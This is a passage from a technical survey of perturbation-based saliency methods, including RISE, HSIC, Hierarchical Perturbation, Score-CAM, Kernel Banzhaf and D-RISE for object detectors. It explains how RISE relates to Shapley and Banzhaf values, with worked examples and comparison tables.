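HSIC is better than RISE on deletion and worse on insertion for all four networks that Novello and colleagues tested. They suggest that RISE maps do better on insertion because they are more spread out and include useful secondary regions, while sharper maps do better on deletion. The Sobol figures match those of Fel and colleagues to the third decimal for every network, even though Fel and colleagues used 2,000 photographs. Novello and colleagues probably reused those figures, so small differences between the Sobol row and the others mean little.

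They argue that HSIC needs n calls to reach a given order of accuracy, while Sobol indices need n(d + 2), or 51 times as many on their grid. This explains an advantage over Sobol attribution but not over RISE, whose error also shrinks with the square root of its number of calls. Some of the advantage over RISE may come from the centring in H, which removes the same noise as centring the scores in RISE. Their tables don't include a comparison with centred RISE at 764 masks, which would settle this.

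The method's binary masks come from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each cell's range. With an even number of masks, each cell is visible in exactly half of them. Like Sobol attribution, the method lacks the soft edges and random shift of RISE, so feature slicing affects both methods more than it affects RISE.

On the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image with 764 calls, while D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors, took 155 seconds with 5,000 calls. HSIC was better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634) and worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074), the reverse of the pattern for classifiers.

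### Hierarchical perturbation: subdividing only what matters

RISE spends as many calls on an empty sky as on the object beneath it. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, start with large regions and divide only those that affect the score. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 8 by 8 cells. Take every block of two by two cells, 49 overlapping blocks in all, and replace each in turn with its own average colour.
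2. For each block, add the resulting drop in score to the saliency map over that block. Ignore any rise in score.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map. Halve the cell size and keep only the new blocks that contain a value above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the remaining blocks until the cells reach the minimum size. Here this takes three rounds, with blocks of 56, 28 and 14 pixels a side.

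The algorithm needs at most 1,236 calls for an image of this size, one for the intact image and one for each of the 49 + 225 + 961 blocks. It needs fewer when the threshold discards blocks. Cooper and colleagues report time instead of calls. On one collection of photographs, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per image and RISE took 25.87. If both ran the network at the same speed and RISE used 8,000 masks, HiPe made roughly 300 calls per image.

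HiPe hit the object in 85.6% of pointing games on one collection and 54.6% on the other. Cooper and colleagues copied the RISE figures from the original paper, which left out the difficult images. Fel and colleagues ran RISE on the full sets with the same type of network and got 86.4% and 54.7%, so HiPe is nearly as good with a small fraction of the model calls. HiPe did slightly better than RISE on insertion (0.68 against 0.65 on one collection) and slightly worse on deletion (0.43 against 0.40).

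HiPe has no random element, so repeated runs give the same map. Cooper and colleagues found that smooth-edged masks made HiPe slightly worse, contrary to what Petsiuk and colleagues assumed for RISE. They also found that filling a block with its average colour worked about 1% better in the pointing game than filling it with zeros or blurring it.

HiPe fails when several parts of an image can stand in for each other. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9 when at least one of two distant fish is visible and 0 when neither is. HiPe hides one place at a time, so one fish always remains visible, the score never drops, and both fish get zero. RISE at p = 0.5 gives each fish 0.9 and an irrelevant cell 0.675, because some masks hide both fish. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using a microwave and an oven as their example. The problem doesn't arise when the classifier depends on both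 features at the same time, since hiding either one lowers the score.

### Other adaptive searches

*BOREx* (2022) refines an existing saliency map with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It defines saliency as the visible-minus-hidden difference of Hatakeyama and colleagues, and works on video as well as images.

*Less is More* (2025) instead searches for a minimal set of regions that accounts for the output. The search depends on how the image is divided into regions. In a test that kept the search fixed but replaced superpixels with outlines drawn by Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, the classifier responded much earlier as regions were revealed, provided that the outlines were fine enough and matched the evidence the classifier used.

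Adaptive methods also lose some of the parallelism that Sarpong and Commey list among the advantages of RISE, because they need earlier results to choose new masks. HiPe can still run the blocks within one round in parallel. With enough hardware, an adaptive method can take longer than RISE even though it makes fewer calls.

### Score-CAM: masks from the network itself

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights masks by their scores, as RISE does, but takes the masks from the network. A convolutional layer produces many activation maps, or channels, each a coarse grid showing where the layer responded to some pattern. Score-CAM enlarges each map to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. The masked image's score minus the score of a baseline image measures how much that channel matters.

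The published algorithm applies a softmax across channels to turn these differences into weights that add up to one. A channel whose raw output is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its weight, so a few channels can dominate the map. The final map is the weighted sum of the activation maps with negative values set to zero, so it shows no evidence against the class.

Score-CAM makes one call per channel, plus one for the activations and one for the baseline. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so a map takes 514 calls, about an eighth of the 4,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for that network. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 channels, so the saving is smaller there.

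Wang and colleagues kept only the most salient half of each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the change in VGG16's score. The score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM maps and 47.0% with RISE maps. It rose in 30.6% of the photographs with Score-CAM and in 14.0% with RISE. On 500 other photographs, they measured the share of each map's total saliency inside the box around the object. This share was 63.7% for Score-CAM and 36.3% for RISE, the lowest of eight methods.

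The last comparison may be unfair to RISE because of the offset in its maps. In the four-cell example, a box around a and b contains only 62.5% of the RISE map's total value. Subtracting 0.3, the value of each irrelevant cell, from every cell raises the share to 100%. The result therefore depends on whether Wang and colleagues removed the offset first. Their deletion and insertion test compares Score-CAM only with two gradient-based relatives, not with RISE.

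Score-CAM makes fewer model calls than RISE, but it needs the activations of a convolutional layer, so it can't explain a model whose activations the user can't access. Its map also depends on the choice of layer.

### Balanced masks for RISE

A user can also keep estimating the visible-minus-hidden difference but choose masks that make the estimate less noisy. The numbers in this part are calculated for the four-cell example, not measured on a real classifier.

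Most of the noise in one cell's value comes from the other cells. The score's variance of 0.09 consists of 0.04 from a alone, 0.04 from b alone and 0.01 from their combination. For the irrelevant cell c, all of this variance is noise. If a and b were visible equally often in the masks that show c and in the masks that hide it, the noise from a alone and from b alone would cancel.

Pairing each mask with its negative, in which the visible and hidden cells are swapped, makes every cell visible in exactly half of the masks. This removes the counting noise from the published formula, but it makes the estimate noisier if the user already centres the scores. The variance of the difference for cell c is then 0.64/N with pairs and 0.36/N with independent masks. If a mask happens to show c together with a and b, its negative hides all three, so the pair counts the same coincidence twice.

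A Plackett–Burman design works better. In this set of masks, all four combinations of visible and hidden occur equally often for any two cells, and 52 masks are enough for 49 cells. The separate effects of a and b then cancel exactly in the value for c, leaving only the effect of their combination, which accounts for a ninth of the variance here. Real classifiers have stronger interactions, so the gain would be smaller. To keep the random shift of RISE, a user could shift all 52 masks together and change the shift for each set. Regression, a common way to estimate Banzhaf and Shapley values, gives a similar gain with ordinary random masks.

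*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* still lists the need for thousands of model calls per slide among the main obstacles to RISE-style methods.

### Comparison

The call counts are for the settings in the original papers, except for HiPe, where the limit follows from the algorithm.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Calls per image | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
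| **RISE** | Mean score with the pixel visible | 4,000 (VGG16) or 8,000 (ResNet50) | Inputs and outputs |
| **Sobol attribution** | Share of the score's variance that involves the cell, without sign | 3,936 (11 by 11 grid); 122 more for signs | Inputs and outputs |
| **HSIC attribution** | Dependence between the cell's visibility and the score, without sign | 764 or 1,536 (7 by 7 grid) | Inputs and outputs |
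| **Hierarchical Perturbation** | Summed drops in score from hiding one block at a time | At most 1,236 (224 by 224 image) | Inputs and outputs |
| **Score-CAM** | Sum of activation maps, weighted by the scores they produce as masks | One per channel plus two; 514 for VGG16 | Activations of a convolutional layer |

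## How RISE relates to Shapley and Banzhaf values

RISE gives each region credit for the scores of the masks that show it. Cooperative game theory studies the same kind of problem: how much each member of a group contributed to what the group earned together. Its two standard answers are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. RISE with p = 0.5 ranks cells by the Banzhaf value, although Petsiuk and colleagues did not have it in mind.

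### Two ways to share out a score

A masked image can be treated as a game whose players are the n cells of the grid. A coalition S is any set of cells, and its payoff v(S) is the model's score when only the cells in S are visible. If S does not contain cell i, the marginal contribution of i to S is v(S ∪ i) − v(S), the change in the score from uncovering i. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of i are both weighted averages of its marginal contributions over all coalitions without i, and they differ only in the weights.

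The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, |S| is the number of cells in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Each size therefore has the same total weight. The same result comes from uncovering the cells one at a time, recording how much the score changes when i appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

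The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight:

ψᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) traces it to Lionel Penrose in 1946, before John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 and James Coleman did so again in 1971.

The weights make a large difference on a grid of 49 cells. About 95% of the coalitions contain between 18 and 31 cells, so these dominate the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives the one empty coalition as much weight as all the coalitions of 24 cells combined.

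In the four-cell image from the first section, the two values agree: 0.4 each for a and b, and zero for c and d. They can differ when three or more cells interact. Suppose the score is 1 if three particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise. If the cells are uncovered in a random order, each of the three has a one-third chance of being the last to appear and raising the score from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Banzhaf value of each is 1/4, because uncovering it raises the score only if the other two are already visible, which is true of one coalition in four. The three Banzhaf values therefore add up to 3/4 rather than the full score of 1.

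The gap between Shapley and Banzhaf values grows quickly with the number of cells the score requires. If the score is 1 when all k cells are visible and 0 otherwise, each cell has a Shapley value of 1/k and a Banzhaf value of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. For an object that fills 16 cells, all of them required, these values are 0.0625 and about 0.00003. Banzhaf values can also sum to more than the total change in the score. If the score is 1 when at least two of three cells are visible and 0 otherwise, each cell has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The three values sum to 1.5, although the score rises only from 0 to 1.

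Banzhaf values lack a property that game theorists call efficiency, which means that the values of all players add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty one. Shapley and Banzhaf values both give zero to a cell that never changes the score and equal values to two interchangeable cells. For both, the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each score.

With the Banzhaf value, unlike the Shapley value, joining two cells into one always gives a cell whose value equals the sum of the old two. In the three-cell example, joining two of the cells gives one cell with a value of 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/4. The third cell's value also rises to 1/2, because it now depends on one partner instead of two. A Banzhaf map on a coarse grid is therefore not simply a summed version of the map on a fine one.

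### RISE as a modified Banzhaf value

Covert and colleagues describe each method in their catalogue by three choices: what replaces the removed part, which behaviour of the model the method explains, and how it summarises the scores of many subsets as one number per feature. They label RISE's summary "mean when included". Occlusion, which hides one region at a time in an otherwise intact image, makes the same first two choices as RISE and differs only in its summary.

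The Banzhaf value is the difference between the mean payoff of the coalitions that include a player and the mean payoff of those that don't. RISE calculates only the first of these means, so one analysis describes it as using a modified version of the Banzhaf value.

At p = 0.5, with independent cells that are either on or off, every coalition of the other cells is equally likely, whether or not cell i is visible. The visible mean is then the plain average of v(S ∪ i), the hidden mean is the plain average of v(S), and their difference is ψᵢ. Since the visible mean is the overall mean score plus (1 − p) times this difference, RISE gives

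S(i) = overall mean score + ψᵢ / 2

The visible mean therefore puts the cells in the same order as their Banzhaf values, and the map differs from those values only in its zero point and scale. The visible mean also gives interchangeable cells equal values, and the map for a sum of scores is the sum of the maps for each score.

This makes it odd to separate RISE from the game-theoretic methods, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does. It lists RISE with occlusion under "direct perturbation", which it says fails to capture interactions between features, and puts Shapley and Banzhaf methods in other categories. The criticism is right for occlusion, but RISE is exactly as sensitive to interactions as the Banzhaf value. Its map doesn't show which part of a cell's value comes from them, however.

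### Where the identity is only approximate

The identity holds for cells on a fixed grid, but a RISE map gives values to pixels, and its grid shifts from mask to mask. On a fixed grid, soft mask edges still leave the game well defined, because the pattern of cells completely determines the masked image. The players are the cells, though, and a pixel between two cell centres gets only a blend of the values of the cells around it.

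The random shift has a larger effect. Each position of the grid divides the photograph into different cells and so defines a different game. With shifts of up to 32 pixels in each direction, there are about a thousand positions. Suppose a feature raises the score from 0 to 1 only when it is completely visible. If the feature fits inside one cell, that cell has a Banzhaf value of 1. If it is split across four cells, each has a value of 1/8. The map averages over all the positions, so its values are not the Banzhaf values of any single game.

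Redrawing masks that hide or show everything also makes the cells dependent, but the effect is noticeable only on very coarse grids. With a keep probability other than 0.5, RISE estimates a different quantity, and the size of the difference follows from a theorem about the Shapley value.

### Owen's integral

*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) defines a function f(x₁, …, xₙ) that equals a game's average payoff when each player i joins independently with probability xᵢ. RISE keeps each mask cell independently with probability p, so if the cells are the players, f(p, …, p) is the overall mean score.

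The function is linear in each variable, so its rate of change in xᵢ equals its value with cell i certainly visible minus its value with cell i certainly hidden. That is the visible-minus-hidden difference. Call it Dᵢ(p). *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as an explicit sum:

Dᵢ(p) = Σ p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

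Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is this difference at p = 0.5. The Shapley value is its average over all p from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Dᵢ(p) dp

If each cell gets an independent, uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1, and the cells are uncovered in order of arrival, every order is equally likely. When cell i arrives at time t, each other cell is already visible with probability t, independently of the others, so cell i's expected marginal contribution is Dᵢ(t). Averaging Dᵢ(t) over t therefore gives the cell's average marginal contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley value.

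At p = 1, the difference is the drop in score from hiding one cell of the intact image, as in occlusion. At p = 0, it is the score of one cell on its own minus the score of a blank image. In the earlier example of two fish, either of which is enough for a score of 0.9, the difference for each fish is 0.9(1 − p). This is zero at p = 1, which is why Hierarchical Perturbation finds neither fish. At p = 0.5 it is 0.45, the same as the Shapley value.

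The Shapley values always sum to the difference between the scores of the intact and blank images, but the Banzhaf values generally don't. As p increases, the mean score rises at a rate equal to the sum of the differences Dᵢ(p) over all cells. Integrating Dᵢ(p) from p = 0 to p = 1 gives cell i's Shapley value, so the Shapley values sum to the total rise in the mean score, from the blank image's score to the intact image's. The Banzhaf values sum to the slope of the mean score at p = 0.5. For example, if the score is 1 when three particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise, the mean score is p³, so the Banzhaf values sum to 0.75 and the Shapley values sum to 1.

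### A ranking that depends on p

The Shapley value averages over p, while RISE uses one p, so a RISE map can rank cells differently from Shapley values, and two RISE maps with different p can rank them differently. Suppose a score gains 0.5 if cells a and b are both visible, and another 0.5 if at least one of cells c and d is visible. Uncovering a raises the score only if b is visible, so the expected gain is 0.5p. Uncovering c raises it only if d is hidden, so the expected gain is 0.5(1 − p).

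| Keep probability | Difference for a and b | Difference for c and d | Visible mean of a and b | Visible mean of c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| **0.75** | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

RISE marks c and d as the important cells when p is below 0.5, and a and b when p is above 0.5, although all four have a Shapley value of 0.25. Sampling more masks would not remove this dependence on p, because the table gives exact averages.

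At p = 0.5 the Banzhaf values tie as well, because no more than two cells interact. Dᵢ(p) is then a straight line, so its average over p, the Shapley value, equals its value at p = 0.5, the Banzhaf value. When three cells interact, the two can rank cells differently. For example, if the score is 0.78 when a, b and c are all visible, plus 0.22 when d is visible, the Banzhaf values are 0.195 for each of a, b and c and 0.22 for d, so RISE at p = 0.5 ranks d first. The Shapley values are 0.26 for each of a, b and c and 0.22 for d, which puts d last.

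A user can check whether the ranking of regions depends on the keep probability p by making maps at several values of p, which takes little extra computation. If one region has a larger visible-minus-hidden difference than another at every p, its Shapley value is also larger. A region's Shapley value is the average of this difference over all p from 0 to 1, so averaging over several values of p estimates it. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses this approach. If at most four cells interact in the score, p = 0.21 and p = 0.79 are enough, by two-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature. For example, if a cell adds 1 to the score only when two other cells are visible, its difference is p². The average of 0.21² and 0.79² is 0.33, and the cell's Shapley value is 1/3.

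### Permutation sampling

The usual basic estimator of Shapley values follows the definition by orders. It draws random orders of the players, records each player's marginal contribution in each order and averages each player's contributions, as *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) describes. With 49 cells, each order takes 48 model calls once the program has scored the blank and intact images. The 8,000 calls that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50 would be enough for about 166 orders, so each cell's value would be an average of about 166 numbers, compared with about 4,000 in RISE.

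The 166 numbers are less noisy, however, because each is the difference between the scores of two nearly identical images. Suppose that only two cells of a 49-cell grid, a and b, matter, with the same scores as in the four-cell image. With N calls, the variance of the estimate for a is about 1.9/N with permutation sampling and 0.2/N with the difference between the visible and hidden means. For an irrelevant cell, permutation sampling has no error, because every marginal contribution is zero, while the difference between the means has a variance of 0.36/N. Permutation sampling therefore does well on models where a cell's marginal contributions are nearly the same in every coalition, and badly on models where they vary widely.

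### Using every mask for every cell

Wang and Jia applied RISE-style averaging to a different problem, the value of training data. Their players are training examples, and the payoff is the accuracy of a model trained on the chosen examples, so one evaluation can require training a network. They draw subsets uniformly at random and estimate the Banzhaf value of example i as the mean accuracy over the subsets that contain i minus the mean over those that don't. They call this maximum sample reuse because every subset contributes to the estimate for every example. The estimator is the same as debiased RISE at p = 0.5 with division by the actual counts.

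Wang and Jia prove that maximum sample reuse needs on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² evaluations to keep the largest error among n players below ε with probability 1 − δ. Estimating each player separately, from its own pairs of subsets, needs n times as many.

They also claim that an efficient estimator of this kind exists only for the Banzhaf value, if all subsets come from one probability distribution and the estimate is the difference between two unweighted means. Under these conditions, each subset of s players counts in the visible mean of its members and in the hidden mean of everyone else. If π is the chance that a player is in the subset, and w(s) is the weight the value gives to a marginal contribution to a coalition of size s, the subset's probability must equal both π · w(s − 1) and (1 − π) · w(s). Each weight is therefore π/(1 − π) times the one before. The Shapley weights don't have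 this pattern for three or more players, so no such distribution exists for them.

The pattern fits the difference Dᵢ(p) for any keep probability p, not only the Banzhaf value. Game theorists call these differences weighted Banzhaf values, and RISE estimates them when p is not 0.5. The claim in the main text of *Data Banzhaf* is therefore slightly too strong, while the heading of its appendix, which refers to "other known semivalues", is more precise. A semivalue is an average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the coalition's size.

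Later estimators reuse samples for Shapley values by dropping one of the two conditions. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) alternates between two distributions of subsets. Subsets from one update the visible mean of every player they contain, and subsets from the other update the hidden mean of every player they lack. The distribution for visible means favors small subsets, to compensate for how rarely a given player appears in one. The proven variance bound with T evaluations is of order log n/(T − n), compared with n/T for permutation sampling. A refined version keeps separate averages for each subset size, so that every subset updates every player.

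*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a similar procedure, the One-for-All estimator. For each size s, it takes the mean payoff of subsets of size s that contain player i and subtracts the mean payoff of subsets of size s − 1 that don't. It averages these differences over all sizes. The estimator evaluates all of the smallest and largest subsets, which takes 2n + 2 evaluations, and samples the rest. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) covers another variant, which subtracts the payoff of a subset's complement from the subset's own payoff and uses the difference for all players at once.

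RISE's efficiency is therefore no longer a reason in itself to prefer Banzhaf values, but stored RISE masks can't simply be reused to estimate Shapley values. With p = 0.5 and 49 cells, a few thousand masks will include practically none with fewer than 10 or more than 39 visible cells, and those sizes carry about 40% of the Shapley weight.

### KernelSHAP and LIME

Both values are also solutions of a regression problem. Suppose one approximates the score of each masked image by a constant plus a number for every visible cell, and chooses the numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible. Covert and colleagues show that the result depends on how much each mask counts. If all subsets count equally, the numbers are the Banzhaf values. If only the intact image and the images with one hidden cell count, they are the drops in score that occlusion measures. They are the Shapley values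 if a subset of s out of n cells has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, fits this regression to a sample of subsets. The weight formula divides by zero for the blank and the intact image, so the fit has to reproduce both scores exactly, which makes the values sum to the difference between them. The weights favour masks that show or hide very few cells. On a grid of 49 cells, about 23% of the total weight falls on masks that show or hide a single cell, which RISE almost never draws.

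The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that KernelSHAP is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows, and its variance is much lower than that of an unbiased version. Drawing each subset together with its complement makes KernelSHAP converge about ten times faster.

LIME is the more general form of the same procedure. It lets the user choose the weights and usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of important features small. With equal weights, no penalty and all possible subsets, LIME returns Banzhaf values. With the Shapley weights instead, it returns Shapley values. LIME and RISE would therefore rank regions in the same order if both used the same cells, the same fill and p = 0.5, and LIME used equal weights and no penalty. In practice, LIME gives more weight to masked images that resemble the original and uses superpixels, so its maps differ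 from RISE's.

### Kernel Banzhaf: regression against averaging

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, turned the regression for Banzhaf values into a practical estimator:

1. Draw a random subset of the features, with all subsets equally likely, and add its complement as a second subset. Repeat until there are m subsets.
2. Evaluate the model on each subset.
3. Write each subset as a row of n numbers, with +½ for every visible feature and −½ for every hidden one.
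4. Find the n values that best reproduce the scores from these rows, by least squares.

Linear regression of the model's score on the masks, with visible cells coded as +½ and hidden cells as −½, provably gives the exact Banzhaf values if it uses all 2ⁿ subsets of the n cells. Over all subsets, the columns for different cells are uncorrelated, so each cell's coefficient equals the mean score when the cell is visible minus the mean score when it is hidden. In a sample of masks, the columns are correlated by chance, so plain averaging assigns importance to irrelevant cells. Regression accounts for these correlations and removes that false importance.

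Pairing each mask with its complement also helps, because the regression then depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels, including any constant offset and all interactions between exactly two cells. Eight calls on the four-cell image show this. The first column lists the cells visible in one mask of each pair.

| Visible cells | Score | Score of the complement | Difference |
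|---|---|---|---|
| **a, b, c, d** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **a, b** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **a, c** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **a, d** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each difference should equal the total value of the visible cells minus the total value of the hidden ones. The only solution is 0.4 for a and b and 0 for c and d, which are the exact Banzhaf values. Pairing made plain averages noisier in the earlier comparison of balanced masks, but regression removes the single-cell effects that caused the extra noise.

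Liu and colleagues compared their method with maximum sample reuse and with separate Monte Carlo estimates for each feature. They used eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features, and decision-tree models, for which a fast algorithm gives the exact Banzhaf values. Every method had 20 model evaluations per feature. The table shows the median error over 50 runs, where the error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The last column is a prediction, explained below.

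| Dataset (features) | Separate estimates | Maximum sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf | Predicted for sample reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes (8)** | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 | 0.0438 |
| **Adult (14)** | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 | 0.0464 |
| **Bank (16)** | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 | 0.0469 |
| **German Credit (20)** | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 | 0.0475 |
| **NHANES (79)** | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 | 0.0494 |
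| **BRCA (100)** | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 | 0.0495 |
| **Communities and Crime (101)** | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 | 0.0495 |
| **TUANDROMD (241)** | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 | 0.0498 |

Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error on every dataset, usually by a factor of ten or more. Maximum sample reuse had nearly the same error on every dataset. If the score is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, the error in one feature's value comes entirely from the other features, which by chance are visible more often in one of the two groups. The expected relative error with n features and m evaluations is then (n − 1)/m, which is just under 0.05 for m = 20n regardless of the dataset. The measured errors are close to this, so nearly all of the error is the kind that regression removes.

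When the score is nearly a sum of separate effects, marginal contributions hardly vary from one coalition to another, so a few of them are enough. This also explains why separate estimates beat maximum sample reuse here, although Wang and Jia found the opposite in a test with ten training examples. Image classifiers are probably less additive, because softmax and redundant features create strong interactions, so regression's advantage over RISE should be smaller for them than in the table. For a purely additive score, RISE with 49 cells, 8,000 masks, centred scores and a fixed grid would have a relative error of 48/8,000, or 0.006.

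The theoretical guarantee is less impressive than the experiments. Liu and colleagues prove that, with on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε) evaluations, the relative error stays below ε · γ with probability 1 − δ. Here γ measures how far the score is from a sum of separate effects. They call γ typically small and give its median as about 100. At that value, a relative error of 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001, and for δ = 0.1 the second term alone comes to 100,000 evaluations per feature. One reason for the large γ may be that it includes the average score, which doesn't affect the Banzhaf values. In the four-cell image γ is 1.25, and it would be 0.125 without the average score. The complements cancel this average in practice, but the guarantee doesn't reflect this.

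The method needs a fixed set of cells, so a version for RISE would have to run one regression for each position of the grid and average the maps. A budget of 8,000 calls would cover 20 positions with 400 masks each, or about eight masks per cell.

### Choosing a target

Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, because it accounts for interactions and divides up the whole score. If a classifier gives an intact photograph 0.90 and a blank one 0.02, a region with a Shapley value of 0.44 accounts for half of the 0.88 difference. A Banzhaf value of 0.44 can't be read as a share of the difference, because the Banzhaf values of all the regions need not add up to 0.88. BSED, an explanation method for object detectors, uses Shapley values.

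An argument against requiring this property is that many uses need only the order of the values. Wang and Jia make this argument for data valuation, where the usual task is to find the worst examples. It also applies to saliency maps used only to show where to look.

Their main argument for the Banzhaf value is robustness. Their payoffs are noisy because training a network twice on the same data gives different accuracies. They valued 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values. However, Banzhaf values were the best at detecting wrong labels on only six of 13 datasets, while Shapley values were the best on three, two of them by a wide margin.

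Wang and Jia also prove that no other semivalue tolerates as much noise. They take two players whose average payoffs differ by at least τ at every coalition size, and calculate the smallest disturbance of the payoffs that can reverse their order. For Banzhaf values, the root mean square of this disturbance across coalitions must be at least τ/2. For Shapley values with 49 players, two millionths of τ can be enough. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the noise falls on the few nearly empty or nearly full coalitions that have the largest Shapley weights.

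This argument is weaker for RISE, because most image classifiers always give the same score to the same masked image. It becomes relevant if the fill value is random or the model's output involves sampling. A related concern applies even to deterministic classifiers. Shapley values depend heavily on images with only one or two visible cells, for which a classifier's scores may mean little. They depend just as heavily on nearly intact images, which have the most trustworthy scores and which RISE at p = 0.5 almost never includes.

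According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which properties the user wants. Anyone reporting a RISE map should therefore state p as well as the fill value, because p determines which game value the map approximates.

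## Explaining object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels the box. RISE can't explain a detector directly, because RISE needs a single score for each masked image and a detector returns a list of labeled boxes. Most detectors first produce many candidate boxes, called proposals. Each proposal has a position, a probability for every class and, in some designs, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The detector then discards proposals with low confidence and those that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, leaving a few final detections.

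The list of proposals also changes with every mask. Covering part of a dog may shift its box, change its label or remove the detection, and the new list doesn't show which proposal corresponds to the original one.

One way around this is to explain only a class probability. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE, when adapted to detectors in this way, explain the label but not the position. These maps also tend to mix up objects of the same class. In an example from *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes, but only the left one contained a nodule. The methods that explain classification highlighted both places. Only D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, gave a separate map for each box.

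### The similarity score in D-RISE

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) gives each masked image a score for how well the detector's best proposal matches the detection to be explained. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Write the detection to be explained as a target: its box, an objectness of 1, and class probabilities of 1 for its label and 0 for all others.
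2. Make N masks as in RISE, and run the detector on each masked image.
3. Calculate the similarity between the target and every proposal for a masked image, and keep the highest value as the score of that mask.
4. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its score.

The similarity is a product of three factors:

similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

The box overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The class similarity is the cosine between the target's and the proposal's lists of class probabilities. Since the target's list is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others, the cosine equals the proposal's probability for the target class divided by the square root of the sum of its squared class probabilities. The product has only these two factors for detectors without an objectness score. Petsiuk and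 colleagues multiply the factors because the product is low whenever any factor is low.

Suppose the target is a dog in a box 200 pixels wide and 200 high. For one masked image, the detector returns two proposals. Proposal A's box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right. Its probabilities are 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "horse", and its objectness is 0.7. (Some detectors score each class separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.) The box shares 160 × 200 = 32,000 square pixels with the target, and their combined area is 48,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The list of probabilities has length √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7, so the class similarity is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Proposal B has exactly the right box and an objectness of 0.9, but its probabilities are 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat".

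| | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal A** | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| **Proposal B** | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The mask gets a score of 0.40 from proposal A, and proposal B has no influence on the map.

The cosine depends only on the proportions between the class probabilities. If the list of probabilities leaves out the "background" class, a proposal with 0.02 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes has a class similarity of 1, the same as a confident one. The objectness score corrects for this in YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in one pass. The formula has no objectness score for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions first and labels them afterwards, so anyone who applies D-RISE to such a detector should check whether the list includes the background.

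### Settings and cost

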